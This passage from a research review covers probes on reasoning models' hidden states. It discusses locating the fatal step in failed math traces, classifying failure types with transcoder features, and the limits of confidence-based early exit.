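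A probe that found the fatal step would let a system return to a point before it. Fatal steps usually come late, with a median position 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A rule that uses only the number of steps L can therefore do quite well by predicting

t = round(f · (L − 1)),

where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the prediction is step 15. The study counts a prediction as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled one, a window of at least 2,000 tokens in the middle of a trace.

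For the 4B model, the researchers trained a probe to identify the fatal step from the hidden states of a finished trace. On average, it was right on 46.3% of 2,289 lost traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes gave a lead over the rule of 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training setting and 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) under another. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimates the success rate at each step. At best, it was right on 43% of the lost traces, compared with 50% for the length rule.

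Noise in the labels, which come from 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, may prevent a better result. If a prefix has a 20% chance of success, four independent rollouts all fail 41% of the time, and eight all fail 17% of the time. When the researchers labelled 815 of the 4B traces with two different sets of rollouts, they classed 84 as lost partway with one set but not with the other.

An error in extracting the hidden states may also have worsened the probes' performance. The extraction code read each step up to 512 tokens too early, so for about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions, but they suspect that the noisy labels matter more.

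### A step defined by what happens later

There is a more basic obstacle while a model is still writing, because whether a step is fatal depends on the success rates of later prefixes, which do not exist yet. Suppose the success rate is 0.40 at step 1 and falls to 0.08 at step 2. In one continuation out of five, the model then finds a useful idea that raises the rate to 0.30, while in the other four the rate falls to 0.025. The average across continuations equals the rate at step 2, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08.

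If a continuation with the useful idea still ends in a wrong answer, its fatal step comes after step 2, whereas a continuation that lacks the idea and never recovers has its fatal step at step 2. The two traces are identical through step 2, and so are their hidden states. A probe reading those states therefore can't correctly classify whether step 2 is fatal in both traces, although it could estimate how likely each outcome is.

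The researchers prove a general version of this argument but caution that it does not explain their results. They did not measure how often continuations diverge in this way. The probe that identifies the fatal step also reads the whole finished trace, including the steps that come after it.

Finding the first incorrect step is a different task, and the text up to that point may be enough to do it. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses the geometry of hidden states to find that step. In a projection of these states, 83.9% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of the steps that followed an error.

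Finding the first incorrect step does not show whether the trace will end in a wrong answer, because the model may correct the mistake later. A trace can also fail without containing a false statement, if the model spends its remaining tokens on a valid but unproductive approach. When there is a mistake, it can be hard to locate. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may result from a mistake several steps earlier.

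Going back to just before the fatal step may not help much, because the success rate there is usually low, although it exceeds 0.25 in some traces. Going back much further may give a better chance of success.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found little benefit from repair in a weaker model that solved 27.8% of its problems on average. A retry that included a diagnosis of the error recovered 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry. At most about 16% of the failures had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable false equation, so there was rarely much correct work to preserve.

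### Out of reach or worth another attempt

Deciding whether to try again requires knowing what kind of failure occurred, but not where. The confidence probe can't identify the kind, because it misses traces that were out of reach about as often as traces that were lost partway. Subhnil and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two. It uses a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates part of a layer's computation with a very large number of features, few of which are active at once.

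The classifier reads one finished wrong trace per problem. The table compares its AUROC with the best AUROC among twelve baselines, which used the question, its difficulty, the text and length of the trace, and token probabilities.

| Predictor | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best baseline without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states, same method | 0.580 | 0.646 |

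The lead over the best baseline was 0.055 for the 8B model, which met the preset margin of 0.05, and 0.049 for the 4B model, which just missed it. The two results are practically the same. Both leads were clearly above zero, but neither result confirms that the true lead exceeds 0.05. Removing problems with doubtful labels raised the lead to 0.083 for the 8B model and 0.065 for the 4B model.

This is the study's best evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about how it failed. The same method applied to the hidden states did worse than the baseline, so the result depends on the transcoder. The transcoder provides 983,040 features, 40 times as many as the 8B model's hidden states. A random expansion to the same width would have been a useful control. The classifier also works only after a trace has ended and someone has determined that the answer is wrong.

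Token probabilities can provide similar guidance without access to hidden states. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, studied 1,423 cases in which a small model had failed a problem at least once. Retrying was enough in 43% of cases, and no tested intervention worked in 20%. In the remaining 37%, retrying usually failed and another intervention did better, such as combining the model's predictions with those of the same model before reasoning training. Features of the token probabilities partly predicted where retrying would help. When problems were grouped by these features, retrying rescued 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another.

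Subhnil and colleagues tested one model family on hard mathematics, and their figures may not hold elsewhere because probes often transfer poorly even between datasets. Their classification of failures also depends on the number and length of the rollouts. The grading contained some mistakes, but correcting the known ones lowered the 8B model's miss rate for traces lost partway only from 81.5% to 80.0%.

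### Confident wrong answers and early exit

A probe's calibration does not show which wrong answers will pass the threshold for early exit, or the consequences of stopping on them. This limits the argument by Boppana and colleagues that good calibration makes a probe suitable for early exit.

Stopping early on a wrong answer barely affects accuracy if the problem is beyond the model's ability or the trace has made an error it won't recover from, because the full reasoning would almost certainly have failed too. Stopping reduces accuracy only if the model could still have corrected its answer. An early-exit rule can therefore keep nearly all of a model's accuracy while returning many wrong answers with high scores, so a high score is a poor reason to trust an answer.

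Min and colleagues estimated how often stopping on a wrong answer prevents a correction. They applied two stopping rules to finished traces from five models and recorded where each would first have stopped. The rule based on confidence in a forced answer would have stopped on a wrong answer 44% of the time, and the full trace later reached the correct answer in 42.4% of those cases. For the rule based on three matching answers, the figures were 64% and 54.8%.

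These rules do not use hidden states. They check after every step, whereas DEER checks its confidence measure only at transition words. When Min and colleagues tested DEER on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its accuracy averaged 57.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for full reasoning.

Abandoning an answer is also not a sign that a trace is failing. In 1,500 traces on MATH-500, Mo and colleagues found 736 in which several consecutive forced answers agreed on a result that the model later abandoned. Of these 736 traces, 84.2% still ended correctly, not far below the share for all traces.

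The miss rates for the Qwen3 models come from scores at the end of the trace with a cutoff of 0.5. Exit rules score earlier points and usually set a higher threshold, so they could produce a different mix of errors. Measuring that mix would require rollouts from the points where a probe stops on a wrong answer. If many of those rollouts succeeded, the exit had cut off a likely correction, but if almost none did, the model needed a new attempt or outside help.
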